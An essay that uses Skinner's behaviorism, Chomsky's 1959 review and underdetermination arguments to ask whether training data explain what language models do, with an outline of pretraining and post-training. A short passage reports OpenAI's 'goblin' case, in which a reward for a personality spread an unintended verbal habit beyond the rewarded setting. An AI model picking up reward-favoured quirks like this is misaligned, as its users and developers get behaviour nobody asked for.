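# Skinner, Chomsky and whether training data explain what neural networks do

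## Explaining behavior by a learner's history

B. F. Skinner (1904–1990), an American psychologist, held that an organism's history of reinforcement explains its behavior, including speech. Reinforcement is a consequence that makes the behavior it follows more frequent. For example, a hungry rat that gets food for pressing a bar will press it more often. In 1959 the linguist Noam Chomsky replied that explanations of this kind leave out what the learner contributes, and he later argued that children hear too little speech to learn grammar from it without built-in help. A similar dispute now concerns neural networks, especially the language models behind chatbots. Neural networks are programs that learn from examples by adjusting millions or billions of internal numbers.

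Environmental determinism holds that an organism's surroundings and past experience explain nearly all of its behavior, and that its inner makeup adds little. The counterpart for AI is the training-data explanation, which attributes a model's behavior to the text it learned from and to what its developers trained it to do. In *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, the AI researchers Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) liken much current work in their field to behaviorist psychology, which in their view got results without a theory of the underlying mechanism.

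The interesting dispute is about dispositions, meaning what a learner tends to do across situations, including ones it has not yet met, rather than about single acts. Suppose a dog has learned in the kitchen to sit when its owner says "sit". Whether it will sit for a stranger in the street depends on its disposition, and a complete record of the kitchen lessons does not obviously settle that. Anything the record does not explain must come from built-in structure, which is whatever the learner has before the learning in question begins. A child's built-in structure includes its genes, and a neural network's includes its design and initial parameter values. What counts as built-in depends on the episode of learning, so what a learner acquires in one episode can be built-in structure for the next.

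### Eight patterns and 256 rules

A small example shows why a learner's history can't fully explain its behavior. Suppose a lamp is wired to three switches, A, B and C, each either up or down. The switches can form 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 patterns. A rule for the lamp assigns "on" or "off" to every pattern, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules, and the learner has to find the right one by watching.

Suppose it watches six patterns. The lamp stays off when all the switches are down and when only one is up, which makes four patterns. It comes on when B and C are up and A is down, and again when A and C are up and B is down. Each observation eliminates half of the rules still in play, from 256 to 128 and so on down to 4. Two patterns remain unseen, and these are the four surviving rules:

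| The lamp is on when... | A and B up, C down | All three up |
|---|---|---|
| at least two switches are up | on | on |
| exactly two switches are up | on | off |
| C is up, and so is A or B or both | off | on |
| C is up, and so is exactly one of A and B | off | off |

All four rules in the table fit everything the learner has seen, and none of them is contrived. This situation, in which several different rules fit all the evidence, is called underdetermination. Nothing in the six observations favors any one rule, though most people would probably guess the one in the top row. For each of the two unseen patterns, two rules give "on" and two give "off", so a learner with no preference among the rules has no basis for predicting either one.

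Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) give the general count in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. If there are $n$ possible inputs and $k$ possible outputs, and the learner has seen $m$ of the inputs, then $k^{n-m}$ rules still fit. For any unseen input, $k^{n-m-1}$ of those rules give each possible output. With the lamp, $n = 8$, $k = 2$ and $m = 6$, so 4 rules fit, and they split two against two on each unseen input.

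More data do not solve this problem. A seventh observation would leave two rules, and they would disagree about the eighth pattern. Each observation eliminates some rules, but the remaining ones still split evenly on every pattern not yet observed. In *A Few Useful Things to Know about Machine Learning*, Pedro Domingos gives a larger example with 100 yes/no variables and a million examples. That leaves 2¹⁰⁰ − 10⁶ patterns unlabeled, and without further assumptions no method of labeling them does better than random guessing. Language models learn from far more than a million examples, but the number of possible texts is larger still, and almost no long prompt appears in their training data.

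The computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980) that a learner cannot generalize beyond its examples without a bias. By bias he meant "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" other than agreement with the examples. Researchers now use the term inductive bias for a learner's preference for some generalizations over others that fit its data equally well. The word is not a criticism here, and Mitchell's list of useful biases includes knowledge of the subject, a preference for simple rules and analogy with things learned earlier.

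A learner's bias can make its predictions worse than chance. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025), a review that retells Mitchell's argument, adds that there is always at least one surviving rule that gets every new case wrong. If the lamp follows the top row of the table, a learner with a firm preference for the bottom row will get both unseen patterns wrong, while coin flips would get one right on average.

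Earlier experience can explain any single bias a learner has, as an environmental determinist would probably argue. It can't explain bias in general, because learning which biases work is itself a learning problem, to which the same counting argument applies. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with a toy version of evolution. Each creature's genes wire it to give one of 19 responses to each of 19 inputs. Each day brings a different input, and only creatures with the right response survive. After three days, all the survivors are right about three inputs. But if the original population contained every possible wiring in equal numbers, only one survivor in 19 gives the right response on day four, which is exactly chance. They suggest that selection could do better than chance in the real world because simple wirings arise more readily than complicated ones.

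So a learner must start with some preference. Most of the dispute between Skinner's side and Chomsky's is over how rich that preference must be. Domingos remarks that very general assumptions, such as that similar cases have similar answers, often help a learner a great deal. An environmental determinist can accept that learners start with such assumptions and keep almost all of their position. Chomsky's case also requires built-in structure specific to language, which is a much stronger assumption, and the lamp example does not show that learners have it.

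Neural networks also have biases before training. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) studies problems like the lamp's, with yes/no inputs and a yes/no output. A sufficiently wide network can represent every possible rule, including all 256 for the lamp. But when experimenters set a network's internal numbers at random, without training it, rules that give the same answer to most patterns turn up disproportionately often. The paper's mathematical analysis shows that this bias grows as the network gets deeper. On its own, the bias would favor the bottom row of the table, where the lamp is on for only two of the eight patterns, but a real network has other biases too and may well settle on a different rule. *Solomonoff induction* (2026), a paper on the general theory of prediction, concludes more broadly that every learning method, including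 deep neural networks, has restrictive biases.

### How a language model is made

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its behavior depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Developers choose an architecture, which determines how the network combines its weights with its input. They then set the weights to random values and begin training.

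In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a network learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. Training adjusts the model to improve a quantity called the objective, which at this stage is the accuracy of those predictions. CSET's *Why Do AI Systems Misbehave*, an explainer from a research center at Georgetown University, gives the example of a model that confidently continues "to be or not to" with "the". The error is large, and an algorithm called the optimizer changes weights throughout the network to make "the" less likely there and "be" more likely. Repeating this step over trillions of tokens turns a network with random weights into a model that can continue almost any text but does not yet behave like an assistant.

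Post-training does that. It is later training on examples, preferences or rewards. Most companies disclose little about their recipes, but the Allen Institute for AI and its university partners published theirs in full, as Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe in *Olmo 3*. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. A further 100 billion, heavier in code and mathematics, prepared the model for what followed, and a short stage accustomed it to long documents. Then came post-training:

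- supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers
- preference tuning, in which it learns from pairs of better and worse answers
- reinforcement learning, in which its own attempts earn reward scores

For the larger version of the model, everything up to post-training took about 47 days and post-training about 9.

Training also involves chance. A random seed is the number that fixes the chance elements of a training run. Two runs that differ only in their seeds mainly differ in their starting weights and the order in which they process the same text.

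One can write all of this as a single function:

$$M = F(D, O;\ A, w_0, U, s)$$

Here $M$ is the trained model, $D$ the data and $O$ the objective. The terms after the semicolon are the architecture $A$, the starting weights $w_0$, the optimizer $U$ and the order of the data $s$. A training-data explanation draws on $D$ and $O$. Most of the terms after the semicolon are built-in structure, but the order of the data fits that label badly, since the sequence of events in an animal's life is part of its history. People who explain models by their data tend to treat the data as an unordered collection and its order as an accident of the run. But Biderman and colleagues note that text a model sees late in training influences it more than text it sees earlier.

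Post-training applies the same function again with new data, a new objective, and the pretrained model in place of $w_0$. Everything the model learned from trillions of tokens in pretraining is built-in structure for post-training.

The replies a user sees depend not only on $M$ but also on the software around the model and the conversation so far, as CSET points out. For example, CSET reports that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 refused to criticize the ruling party when people used the company's service, but not when they ran the weights on their own machines. If so, the refusals came from the product rather than the model, and no study of the training data would have explained them.

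### Three claims about data

People who say that a model "is" its training data may mean that the data contribute to its dispositions, that the data determine its dispositions once the learner is specified, or that someone could predict its dispositions from the data alone. These claims differ greatly in strength, and people often cite evidence for the weakest as if it supported the strongest.

Hardly anyone disputes that data contribute to what a learner does. A child who grows up among Japanese speakers learns Japanese, and Chomsky never denied this. The Olmo 3 family is a clear example among language models. Its developers post-trained one base model into two versions, one that reasons at length before it answers and another that answers directly. The two versions behave differently because their later training was different.

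Whether data fix dispositions once the learner is given depends on what "the learner" includes. If it includes everything other than the data, down to the random seed, the claim is nearly trivial, because repeating the same calculation gives the same result, apart from small hardware irregularities. The claim has real content when "the learner" means only a kind of learner, such as a certain architecture with a certain optimizer. It then implies that two runs on the same data should end with the same dispositions whatever the seed, which experimenters can check by training the same network several times with different seeds.

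A related ambiguity arises in data attribution, the attempt to find which training examples caused a given behavior. Biderman and colleagues distinguish methods that estimate an example's effect across hypothetical retrainings on reshuffled data from methods that estimate its effect on one model in its actual training run. Researchers often confuse the two, though they answer different questions.

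James Betker (2023) made the case for data most boldly in *The "it" in AI models is the dataset*, a blog post written after nearly a year of training models at OpenAI. He had noticed that large networks of quite different design, trained long enough on the same images, ended up producing the same pictures. He concluded that a model's behavior is "determined by your dataset, nothing else." The lamp example shows why this doesn't follow. If many networks fill the gaps in their data in the same way, that shared tendency cannot come from the data. We would expect the same convergence whether the networks had similar biases or had none that mattered.

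A network's design can also affect how well it learns from the same text. In *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained more than 6,000 small language models and varied the activation functions, the simple curves through which a network passes its intermediate results. They tuned the shape of the curves on one kind of text, froze them, and trained new models from scratch on another kind, so only 128 numbers carried over. Models with curves tuned on mathematics questions did worse at ordinary English and code than models with standard curves trained on the same text. The models were tiny by current standards, and the experiments measured how well they learned, not their dispositions. Still, the result counts against the view that training data alone explain what a network does.

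Even if Betker were right and every large network did converge, that would not by itself mean that anyone could predict the result. The data may allow only one outcome, yet there may be no way to find out which one without doing the training. Biderman and colleagues observe that researchers seldom state in advance what a model will do. The main exception is the model's overall prediction error, which developers can forecast fairly well from its size and the computing power they intend to use. They can't forecast particular dispositions as well. If a developer wants an image generator to draw women in a given profession as often as women work in it, matching that share in the training images is not enough, and no one has a training method that reliably produces the desired share.

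Tracing a model's behavior to its training can be very different from predicting it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1 in late 2025. The company traced much of the increase to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. The reward gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Yet during training the habit also grew, by nearly the same proportion, in responses where the personality was switched off and the reward did not apply. OpenAI thinks that reusing the model's own answers as later training data may have helped to spread the habit.

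An audit of the reward beforehand might well have revealed that it favored goblins, but it would not have shown that the habit would appear outside the one setting in which OpenAI rewarded it.

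## 1938–1957: Skinner's account of behavior and speech

Skinner's *The Behavior of Organisms* (1938) is mostly about rats that press a bar for food in a setting where the experimenter could control almost everything that happened to them. He extended the principles he drew from this work to human conduct in *Science and Human Behavior* (1953) and to speech in *Verbal Behavior* (1957). The animal experiments are careful and easy to repeat. The two later books contain few experiments on people, so their claims depend on how well the animal results apply to them.

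### The bar and the pellet

A hungry rat sits in a small box with a bar on one wall and a food tray nearby. The experimenter drops pellets into the tray now and then until the rat eats each one as soon as it arrives, then connects the bar to the pellet dispenser. Eventually the rat leans on the bar and a pellet drops, and soon the rat is pressing often. If the experimenter disconnects the dispenser, the rat gradually stops pressing, which Skinner called extinction.

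Skinner called bar-pressing an operant and contrasted it with respondents, which are reactions that a particular stimulus sets off, such as the kick that follows a tap below the kneecap. The Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov had found that a new stimulus can come to set off a respondent, as when a dog that regularly hears a sound before it gets food begins to salivate at the sound. No particular stimulus sets off a bar press. The rat presses the bar, and the consequence makes further presses more or less likely. An operant is defined by its effect, so a press with the left paw and a press with the nose are the same operant if both move the bar.

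Psychologists already knew that consequences change behavior. In 1898 the American psychologist Edward Thorndike shut cats in boxes that they could open by working a latch, and they escaped faster with repeated trials. Skinner objected that escape time depends on how many other things a cat can do in that particular box, so a curve of escape times may reflect the box as much as the cat. He instead counted how often one simple response occurred per minute, and took this rate as a sign of the response's strength, meaning its probability of occurring. He recorded the responses with a device called a cumulative recorder, in which paper moved past a pen at constant speed and each response moved the pen up one step, so a steeper line meant a higher rate.

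The experimenter can also arrange for pressing to produce pellets only while a light is on. At first the rat presses in both the light and the dark, but its pressing in the dark gradually extinguishes, until it presses mostly when the light is on. Skinner called such a light a discriminative stimulus. It makes a press more probable because pressing has produced food in its presence, but it does not force a press the way a tap on the knee forces a kick.

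This gave Skinner the three-part unit he used from then on: an occasion, a response and a consequence. He explained an animal's behavior by describing the circumstances, what the animal did, and what had followed when it did the same thing before.

Some behavior is so rare that an experimenter could wait hours, days or even weeks for a first instance to reinforce. Skinner's solution was shaping, which means reinforcing small steps toward the behavior. To get a pigeon to peck a spot on the wall, the experimenter feeds it for turning slightly toward the spot, then only for moving closer, then only for bringing its head forward, and finally only for touching the spot with its beak. This usually takes two or three minutes with a hungry bird that knows the box. Skinner compared the process to a sculptor shaping a lump of clay, but noticed that the comparison fails at the last step. The pigeon's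 head moves closer gradually, but the peck appears as a complete movement, which might be an old habit or inherited. Skinner thought that inherited units of behavior were rare, at least among vertebrates.

No physical property distinguishes reinforcing events from others. Skinner wrote, "The only defining characteristic of a reinforcing stimulus is that it reinforces." To find out whether an event reinforces a given animal's behavior, one has to try it. The definition becomes circular only if someone adds that the event strengthened the behavior *because* it was reinforcing.

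Animals can also acquire new reinforcers. If a light regularly comes on just before food, a hungry pigeon will work for the light alone. These conditioned reinforcers, also called secondary reinforcers, mattered a great deal to Skinner's account of people, because the rewards of human actions often come late. Someone who puts up storm windows in October gets no warmth from them until January, but a neighbor's approval comes at once. Money is an especially general conditioned reinforcer because people can exchange it for so many things that it works whether or not they are hungry.

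### Schedules of reinforcement

In the earliest experiments, every press produced a pellet. Skinner made the pellets by hand, and one Saturday afternoon around 1930, when the supply was running low, he decided to reinforce only one press a minute. On this fixed-interval schedule, a press produces a pellet only if at least a minute has passed since the last pellet. A rat could collect nearly all the available pellets, about sixty an hour, with about sixty presses, but to Skinner's amazement it pressed more than before. A fixed-ratio schedule delivers a pellet after a set number of presses, such as twenty, and produces a different pattern of pressing.

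*Schedules of Reinforcement* (Ferster and Skinner, 1957) reports experiments, mostly on pigeons, that ran day and night and recorded about a quarter of a billion responses over more than 70,000 hours. Pigeons on a fixed-interval schedule typically pause after food and then peck faster and faster until the next food is due, which produces a row of scallops on the record. In one experiment, the pigeon could see a clock-like signal that changed steadily as the interval ran out. Once the bird's pecking followed the clock, the experimenters ran it backward. The scallop turned upside down, with the bird pecking fast early in the interval, when pecks could not produce food, and slowly as food came due.

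Schedules also affect how long behavior lasts once the food stops. Responses that were rewarded only now and then persist much longer than responses that were rewarded every time, even if the animal received the same amount of food. After some schedules, Skinner reported, a pigeon may respond as many as 10,000 times before it more or less stops. Other pigeons still pecked at length when tested six years after their last reinforced response, about half a pigeon's normal life. A bird's past schedule explains this persistence much better than a stubborn character does.

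Carl Cheney, a behavioral psychologist who wrote a foreword to the reprint of Ferster and Skinner's book, adds that nobody can tell from a cumulative record which species made it. Skinner took this likeness as a sign that the basic laws of behavior are the same across species. It is good evidence, but it covers less than it seems to, because the box reduces an animal's behavior to one easy movement and the experimenter has chosen a reinforcer that works for that animal. Skinner said that the likeness appears once one has allowed for differences in how species make contact with their surroundings, but those differences may be much of what distinguishes a pigeon from a rat.

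### Explaining behavior from outside

Skinner called the general method a functional analysis. It treats behavior as the dependent variable and looks for the external conditions that determine it, in order to predict and control it. In 1953 Skinner held that a science of behavior has to assume determinism from the start: "we must assume that behavior is lawful and determined." Skinner expected to find that "what a man does is the result of specifiable conditions," and thought that anyone who knew the conditions could anticipate the man's actions and to some extent determine them. Skinner thought most people accept this idea only halfway, because they excuse a delinquent's conduct by pointing to circumstances but give great men personal credit for their achievements.

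Everyday explanations of behavior usually point to something inside the person, and Skinner thought many of them were empty. Saying that a woman plays the piano well because she has musical ability states the same fact twice, since her playing is the only evidence of the ability. Similarly, when a professor goes to the wrong classroom, people say it happened because his mind was absent, but this adds nothing to the fact that he went to the wrong room.

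Some inner states are real, such as the bodily changes that go with thirst, and for these Skinner had a different argument. Suppose a man who has gone all day without water drinks a glass of it. The lack of water made him thirsty, and the thirst made him drink. Write $h$ for his history, $s$ for his inner state and $b$ for his behavior. If the history fixes the state, so that $s = g(h)$, and the state fixes the behavior, so that $b = f(s)$, then

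$$b = f(g(h))$$

and the behavior is a function of the history. The state has dropped out. Skinner concluded that inner states may well exist but are "not relevant in a functional analysis."

There were also practical reasons. In 1953 nobody could measure a man's thirst from his nervous system at the moment he reached for a glass, and thirst could be produced only by external means, such as withholding water or feeding him salt. Skinner granted that direct information about the state would be the more convenient predictor, because the analyst would not need to know the man's history.

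The algebra is correct, but it is not enough to support Skinner's larger claim. The functions $f$ and $g$ are properties of the organism, so two animals with the same history and a different makeup can behave differently, just as two learners who had watched the same six patterns of the lamp could disagree about the next one. An analyst who ignores the inside of an animal can still find out by experiment how it responds to histories like those already tried. To predict its response to a new kind of history, the analyst has to know or guess something about $f$ and $g$. Skinner guessed that they are simple and much the same everywhere.

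### Speech as behavior

According to the B. F. Skinner Foundation, Skinner sat next to the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead at a dinner in 1934 and explained behaviorism to him. Whitehead agreed that science might explain most human behavior, but not speech. He challenged Skinner to explain why he was sitting there saying, "No black scorpion is falling upon this table." Skinner began his book on speech the next morning and took more than twenty years to finish it.

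Skinner defined verbal behavior as "behavior reinforced through the mediation of other persons." A thirsty man can walk to the tap and get water himself, but if he says "Water!" he gets it only when someone else brings it. By this definition, pointing, writing and tapping out a telegram are verbal too. Skinner refused to explain a remark by the idea or meaning it expresses, because nobody can observe the idea apart from the words, and a speaker who tries to say what he meant only produces more words. He located what people call the meaning of a remark in the conditions that led the speaker to make it.

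Skinner therefore sorted speech by what controls it. According to a commentary that the B. F. Skinner Foundation published in 2014, the only new terms Skinner coined were the names of six elementary operants and the autoclitic. Five of the seven carry most of the argument:

| Term | What controls the response | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mand | something the speaker lacks or wants to escape | "Candy!" from a child who has had none for a while |
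| Tact | an object or event the speaker perceives | "It's raining," from someone at a window |
| Echoic | words the speaker has just heard and repeats | a pupil saying a new word after the teacher |
| Intraverbal | other words, which the response does not copy | "blue," after "red, white..." |
| Autoclitic | the speaker's own other verbal behavior | "I think," in "I think it's raining" |

The same word can be any of several operants, and its sound alone does not show which. "Fire!" is a mand when an officer orders soldiers to shoot and a tact when someone shouts it on seeing flames.

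A request at dinner shows how the scheme works. A hungry diner is sitting with someone who can reach the bread. That person's presence is the occasion for asking, because asking has worked before when someone was there to hear it. The diner says "Bread, please." For the listener, those words are an occasion when passing the bread is the successful response, and the listener passes it. The bread reinforces the asking, so the diner is more likely to ask in the same way when next hungry. The diner's "Thank you" reinforces the passing, and "You're welcome" reinforces the thanks. Skinner described the whole exchange as the behavior of two people and saw no need to add that an idea had traveled between them.

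Most remarks have several causes. A customer who orders coffee in a restaurant may well want it, but the smell of coffee, the word on the menu, the waiter's question and an order from the next table also make the word "coffee" more likely.

The analogy between speech and laboratory behavior is weaker when it comes to measurement. The animal work was precise because it measured rate of response, but people don't repeat a request such as "Bread, please" many times a minute. For speech, Skinner proposed other signs of a response's strength, such as how loudly, how promptly and how repeatedly a person says something, but he admitted that they do not always agree. A pupil who has half forgotten an answer may hesitate and then say it loudly, so the delay suggests a weak response and the volume a strong one.

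The intraverbal raises a different difficulty. In word-association tests people often answer "lake" with "sea," and Skinner explained this by saying that the two words frequently occur together. Longer prompts narrow the choice. "Red" alone may bring out "green," "blue" or "color," but "red, white" will bring out "blue" from most Americans. Strictly, each of these links needs a reinforcing event in the speaker's past. Skinner acknowledged this, but added that it is generally enough to show that one word is likely to occur in the context of the other. That comes close to explaining the links by past exposure instead of past reinforcement, which is a different theory of learning. It resembles how a language model learns to continue text in pretraining more than how a rat learns to press a bar.

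### New sentences

People constantly say things they have never said before, and a theory based on past reinforcement has to explain how. Part of Skinner's answer was that a response spreads to situations that resemble those in which it was reinforced. People learn to say "Stop!" because listeners stop, and then they shout it at a car with bad brakes or a cue ball about to drop into a pocket. He also argued that small units recombine, so a child who can echo the separate sounds of a language can repeat almost any new word at once, without shaping.

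In Skinner's account, the important device for whole sentences is the autoclitic frame, a pattern with open slots such as "X tickled Y" or "Y was tickled by X." A speaker who has used the first frame often enough can say "the nurse tickled the mayor" the first time a situation calls for it. The speaker says the nouns in response to the two people and uses the frame in response to the relation between them.

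This is a reasonable account of how someone uses a frame, but it does not adequately explain how anyone acquires the right one. If all the tickling a child has heard about took place within the family, the examples fit "X tickled Y" for any X and Y, but they also fit a frame that admits only relatives, so the examples again underdetermine the frame. Skinner could reply that generalization follows similarity, but then it depends largely on the learner's sense of what is similar, and the theory explains little about where that sense comes from. Skinner discussed many examples of grammatical patterns but did not attempt a systematic analysis of English grammar.

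Although small units can be recombined in echoing and reading aloud, Skinner also conceded that intraverbals have no comparable set of basic parts. A new prompt may produce an answer because it resembles old prompts, but Skinner saw no reason to expect such answers to be consistent, and he cited experiments in which Thorndike found they were not.

In an epilogue to the book, Skinner suggested that Whitehead's scorpion was a metaphor for behaviorism, which they had discussed at dinner, and that Whitehead was rejecting it. The guess is clever and may be right, but a few other guesses would fit the remark equally well, and nobody could have predicted what Whitehead said.

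### What the speaker contributes

Skinner thought that food, water and sex reinforce behavior because animals that responded to them this way had an evolutionary advantage, so he did not believe, as people often say, that organisms start out blank. The inherited human taste for sugar was useful until people began to refine sugar on a large scale a few hundred years ago, and it has not changed since. A newborn's crying is unlearned, and in Skinner's view it becomes verbal only when the attention it brings starts to reinforce it. Catania (2003), in *B. F. Skinner's Science and Human Behavior*, sees the 1953 book as a turn from physics toward biology as the model for a science of behavior. Skinner gave heredity little space mainly because no one can alter it after conception, so it is of little use for controlling behavior. That is a good reason for an experimenter to concentrate on other things,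 but it is not evidence that heredity matters little.

Skinner claimed that the speaker's own contribution to speech is simple and involves nothing peculiar to speech. "No assumption is made of any uniquely verbal characteristic," Skinner wrote in 1957, adding that experimental results from other species had proved "surprisingly free of species restrictions." In 1953 Skinner had been more cautious, writing that until someone had tried to deal with people and animals in the same terms, it would be equally rash to say that there was an essential difference between them or that there was none. Skinner thought human superiority had to be "of some other sort" than faster learning, since a single reinforcement can change what a rat or a pigeon does.

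Skinner reported no new experiments on speech in *Verbal Behavior*, so the book could not settle the matter. In the first chapter he called it "an exercise in interpretation rather than a quantitative extrapolation of rigorous experimental results." The nearest thing to an experiment in it is a classroom demonstration by his friend Fred Keller. The instructor speaks a few sentences that contain "summing up" and "additional," writes a 5 above a 4 on the blackboard, and tells the students to do it on paper. After some more sentences, with words such as "multiple," "times" and "product," the instructor writes a 4 above a 3. Almost always, more students multiply the second time, though Skinner gave no counts. The demonstration suggests that recent words can make people more likely to use one of two skills they already have, but it has no bearing on how they learned arithmetic or English.

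Skinner set a demanding test: people understand speech to the extent that they can predict particular utterances and eventually produce them. He wrote, "The ultimate aim is the prediction and control of verbal behavior." Of the three claims that people now make about training data, Skinner made the equivalent of the second, that for a given learner, history determines dispositions. He hoped that the third, prediction, would follow.

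Skinner also accepted that the relevant history is often lost. A psychologist cannot say for certain why Leonardo painted as he did, just as a physicist who knows all about mortar cannot say for certain why the old bell tower in Venice fell. The comparison is fair for single events. But physicists learned about mortar by testing it, whereas Skinner took his laws of speech from experiments on animals pecking and pressing levers, which was one of the main things Chomsky attacked in 1959.

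## 1959: Chomsky's review of Verbal Behavior and the replies to it

In 1959 the journal *Language* published *Verbal behavior by B. F. Skinner (review)*, a 33-page review of Skinner's book by Noam Chomsky, who was 30 and teaching at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It was reprinted there in 2024 to mark the journal's centenary. Chomsky accepted the results of the animal experiments as genuine, but he argued that words such as "stimulus" and "reinforcement", which have a fairly clear meaning in experiments on rats, lose it when Skinner applies them to people talking. In his view, the words cover almost no speech if taken literally, and are just new names for ordinary notions such as wanting and referring if taken loosely.

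Skinner never answered the review. He recalled receiving a 55-page typescript in 1958 from someone he had never heard of, reading half a dozen pages, and stopping because he decided that it missed the point of his book. The best-known reply was *On Chomsky's Review of Skinner's Verbal Behavior* (1970), by the psychologist Kenneth MacCorquodale. He reduced the criticisms to three: that Skinner's account of speech was an untested hypothesis, that Skinner's technical terms merely paraphrased everyday ones, and that speech is too complex to explain without a theory of the speaker's nervous system and genes. MacCorquodale rejected all three. He also argued, at least partly correctly, that a good part of the review was aimed at behaviorists other than Skinner.

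### Behavior as a function of the past

Skinner presented the claim that behavior is a function of external conditions as a bold thesis. Chomsky replied that this only states the problem. Anyone who wants to predict what a person will do, and who can't look into the nervous system, can rely only on what has happened to the person and how the person behaves now, so everyone in that position looks for a function that connects the two. The disagreement is over how complicated the function is and how much the organism adds to it.

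Skinner's formula $b = f(g(h))$ is true of a pocket calculator, because what it displays is a function of the keys someone has pressed, but the formula doesn't specify whether the calculator adds or multiplies. If the only record is that someone entered 2 and 2 and got 4, it could be doing either. Chomsky thought that if the organism itself contributes a lot to its behavior, researchers have to study the behavior and the organism's capacities in detail first, and will be able to predict the behavior only later, if at all.

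MacCorquodale replied that complicated behavior need not have complicated causes, and that Skinner had never treated genes and reinforcement as competing explanations. A simple learner with a long and varied history can acquire very complicated habits, so elaborate speech is not in itself evidence of elaborate built-in structure. But this leaves open whether the speaker's contribution is simple, so it does not support Skinner's claim that it is.

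Readers of the review often forget that Chomsky also left open how much of language learning comes from a child's surroundings and how much from the child. He concluded that neither evidence nor argument supported "any specific claim" about this. So his first criticism holds up, but it doesn't show that he was right about what the child contributes.

### Laws that are true by definition

A rat in an experiment may sniff the floor, freeze at a noise in the corridor, scratch itself and press the bar. If the experimenter counts every event that reaches the rat as a stimulus and everything the rat does as a response, most of this behavior has not been shown to be lawful. If the experimenter instead counts events as stimuli and responses only when they go together in a smooth, repeatable way, behavior is lawful by definition, but it no longer includes the sniffing and scratching.

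Skinner had chosen the narrow definitions in 1938. Chomsky charged that in 1957 he used both the narrow and the broad ones. In Chomsky's account, Skinner cited laboratory results to show that his system was scientific and used loose analogies to show that it covered a great deal, though the same terms might have little meaning in common in the two places.

The clearest case is the strength of a response. Skinner could measure it in the box as presses per minute, but in speech he had only signs such as loudness, speed and repetition. His example was someone who sees a prized work of art and exclaims "Beautiful!" Chomsky pointed out that, by these signs, the strongest response would be to shriek the word at once and keep shrieking it. Looking for a long time and then murmuring it would be a very weak response, though it might please the owner just as much. Skinner had also written that scientists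 confirm an assertion by adding variables that increase its probability. Chomsky replied that one could then confirm a theory by aiming machine guns at crowds told to shout it.

MacCorquodale agreed that Skinner's account was an untested hypothesis, but replied that this didn't make it false. The hypothesis was that speech obeys laws which experimenters had already established for other behavior. David Palmer, a psychologist in Skinner's tradition, developed the point in *On Chomsky's Appraisal of Skinner's Verbal Behavior* (2006). Scientists regularly use principles from controlled experiments to interpret events they can't control, and Palmer held that such an interpretation is more than a guess because the principles already have experimental support. A geologist reasons this way when explaining a canyon by erosion without having watched it form.

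This is a good defense of the kind of book Skinner wrote, which he himself had called an exercise in interpretation. But the geologist can measure the speed of the river and the hardness of the rock, and those terms mean the same in the canyon as in the laboratory. Skinner had no comparable measure for "Beautiful!" The criticism therefore seriously weakens his statement that the basic processes behind speech were "fairly well understood". It weakens the research program much less. Chomsky himself wrote that a young science can admit without embarrassment that it hasn't yet shown behavior to be lawful.

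### The visitor who says "Dutch"

One of Skinner's examples of a tact, a remark prompted by something in view, was a person looking at a painting and saying "Dutch". He attributed the remark to extremely subtle properties of the painting. Chomsky supposed that the person had instead said that the painting clashed with the wallpaper or was hanging too low, or had asked whether anyone remembered last summer's camping trip. He argued that Skinner could only say that some other property of the painting controlled each of those remarks. Similarly, on Skinner's account, redness controls the remark when someone looks at a red chair and says "red", and whatever makes it a chair controls the remark when they say "chair".

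An object has at least as many properties as people have ways of describing it, so the analyst can always find a suitable one to call the stimulus after hearing what the speaker says. Chomsky wrote, "We identify the stimulus when we hear the response." He concluded that Skinner's stimuli were no longer part of the outside world, and that talk of stimulus control concealed a return to the mental explanations Skinner had set out to replace.

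One can put the objection more generally. Let $r$ be any remark the visitor might make, and let $p(r)$ be the property that the analyst would cite to explain it. If there is a $p(r)$ for every $r$, the analyst has an explanation ready for "Dutch", for "Tilted" and for the camping trip, and none of these explanations gives any reason to expect one remark over another. **A cause that can be identified only after the behavior, and only from the behavior, explains nothing.**

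The word "only" matters here because many good explanations come after the fact. A doctor who finds arsenic in a dead man's body explains the death afterward, but a chemist could have found the arsenic without knowing that the man was dead, and would have found none if the man had died in a car crash. A cause fails the test when the only evidence for it is the thing it is supposed to explain.

Skinner had used the same test to dismiss musical ability as an explanation of piano playing. The test also applies to Chomsky. If the only evidence that children have an inborn capacity for grammar is that they learn grammar, the capacity explains as little as musical ability did, so Chomsky's side needed further evidence about what the capacity is like.

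MacCorquodale replied that remarks have many causes. Skinner never thought that the painting alone determines what a visitor says. The visitor's education, the listener and what someone has just asked also matter. That explains why nobody can predict what a stranger in a gallery will say, but it doesn't make the explanation of the remark any better, because a longer list of possible causes gives the analyst more to choose from after hearing the remark.

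An experimenter can rescue it by naming the cause beforehand. Suppose she suspects that the painter's handling of light prompts "Dutch". She makes a copy with flat light, then shows the original to one group of students and the copy to another group from the same art course. If she is right, fewer students will say "Dutch" to the copy, but about as many will say that it is hanging too low. Experimenters do much the same with pigeons when they vary the color and shape of a lit disc separately. Chomsky allowed that in highly artificial cases one can control which property a person responds to, and this would be one of them.

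Researchers had already done some experiments on speech that pass the test. In a footnote that gets much less attention than the painting, Chomsky mentioned a survey of several dozen studies in which the experimenter said "right" or "good" whenever a subject produced, for example, a plural noun. In most of the studies, subjects went on to produce more of them, usually without noticing. The experimenters had chosen both the kind of word and the reinforcer in advance. Chomsky called the results positive and not wholly expected, and said only that it wasn't obvious what insight they gave into normal conversation.

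An explanation can pass the test and still be uninteresting. Skinner gave a recipe for getting someone to say "pencil", which included putting a large, unusual pencil in plain sight and asking the person to say the word. The causes are all in place before the response, and the recipe would surely work, but anyone could have predicted that without a theory of verbal behavior.

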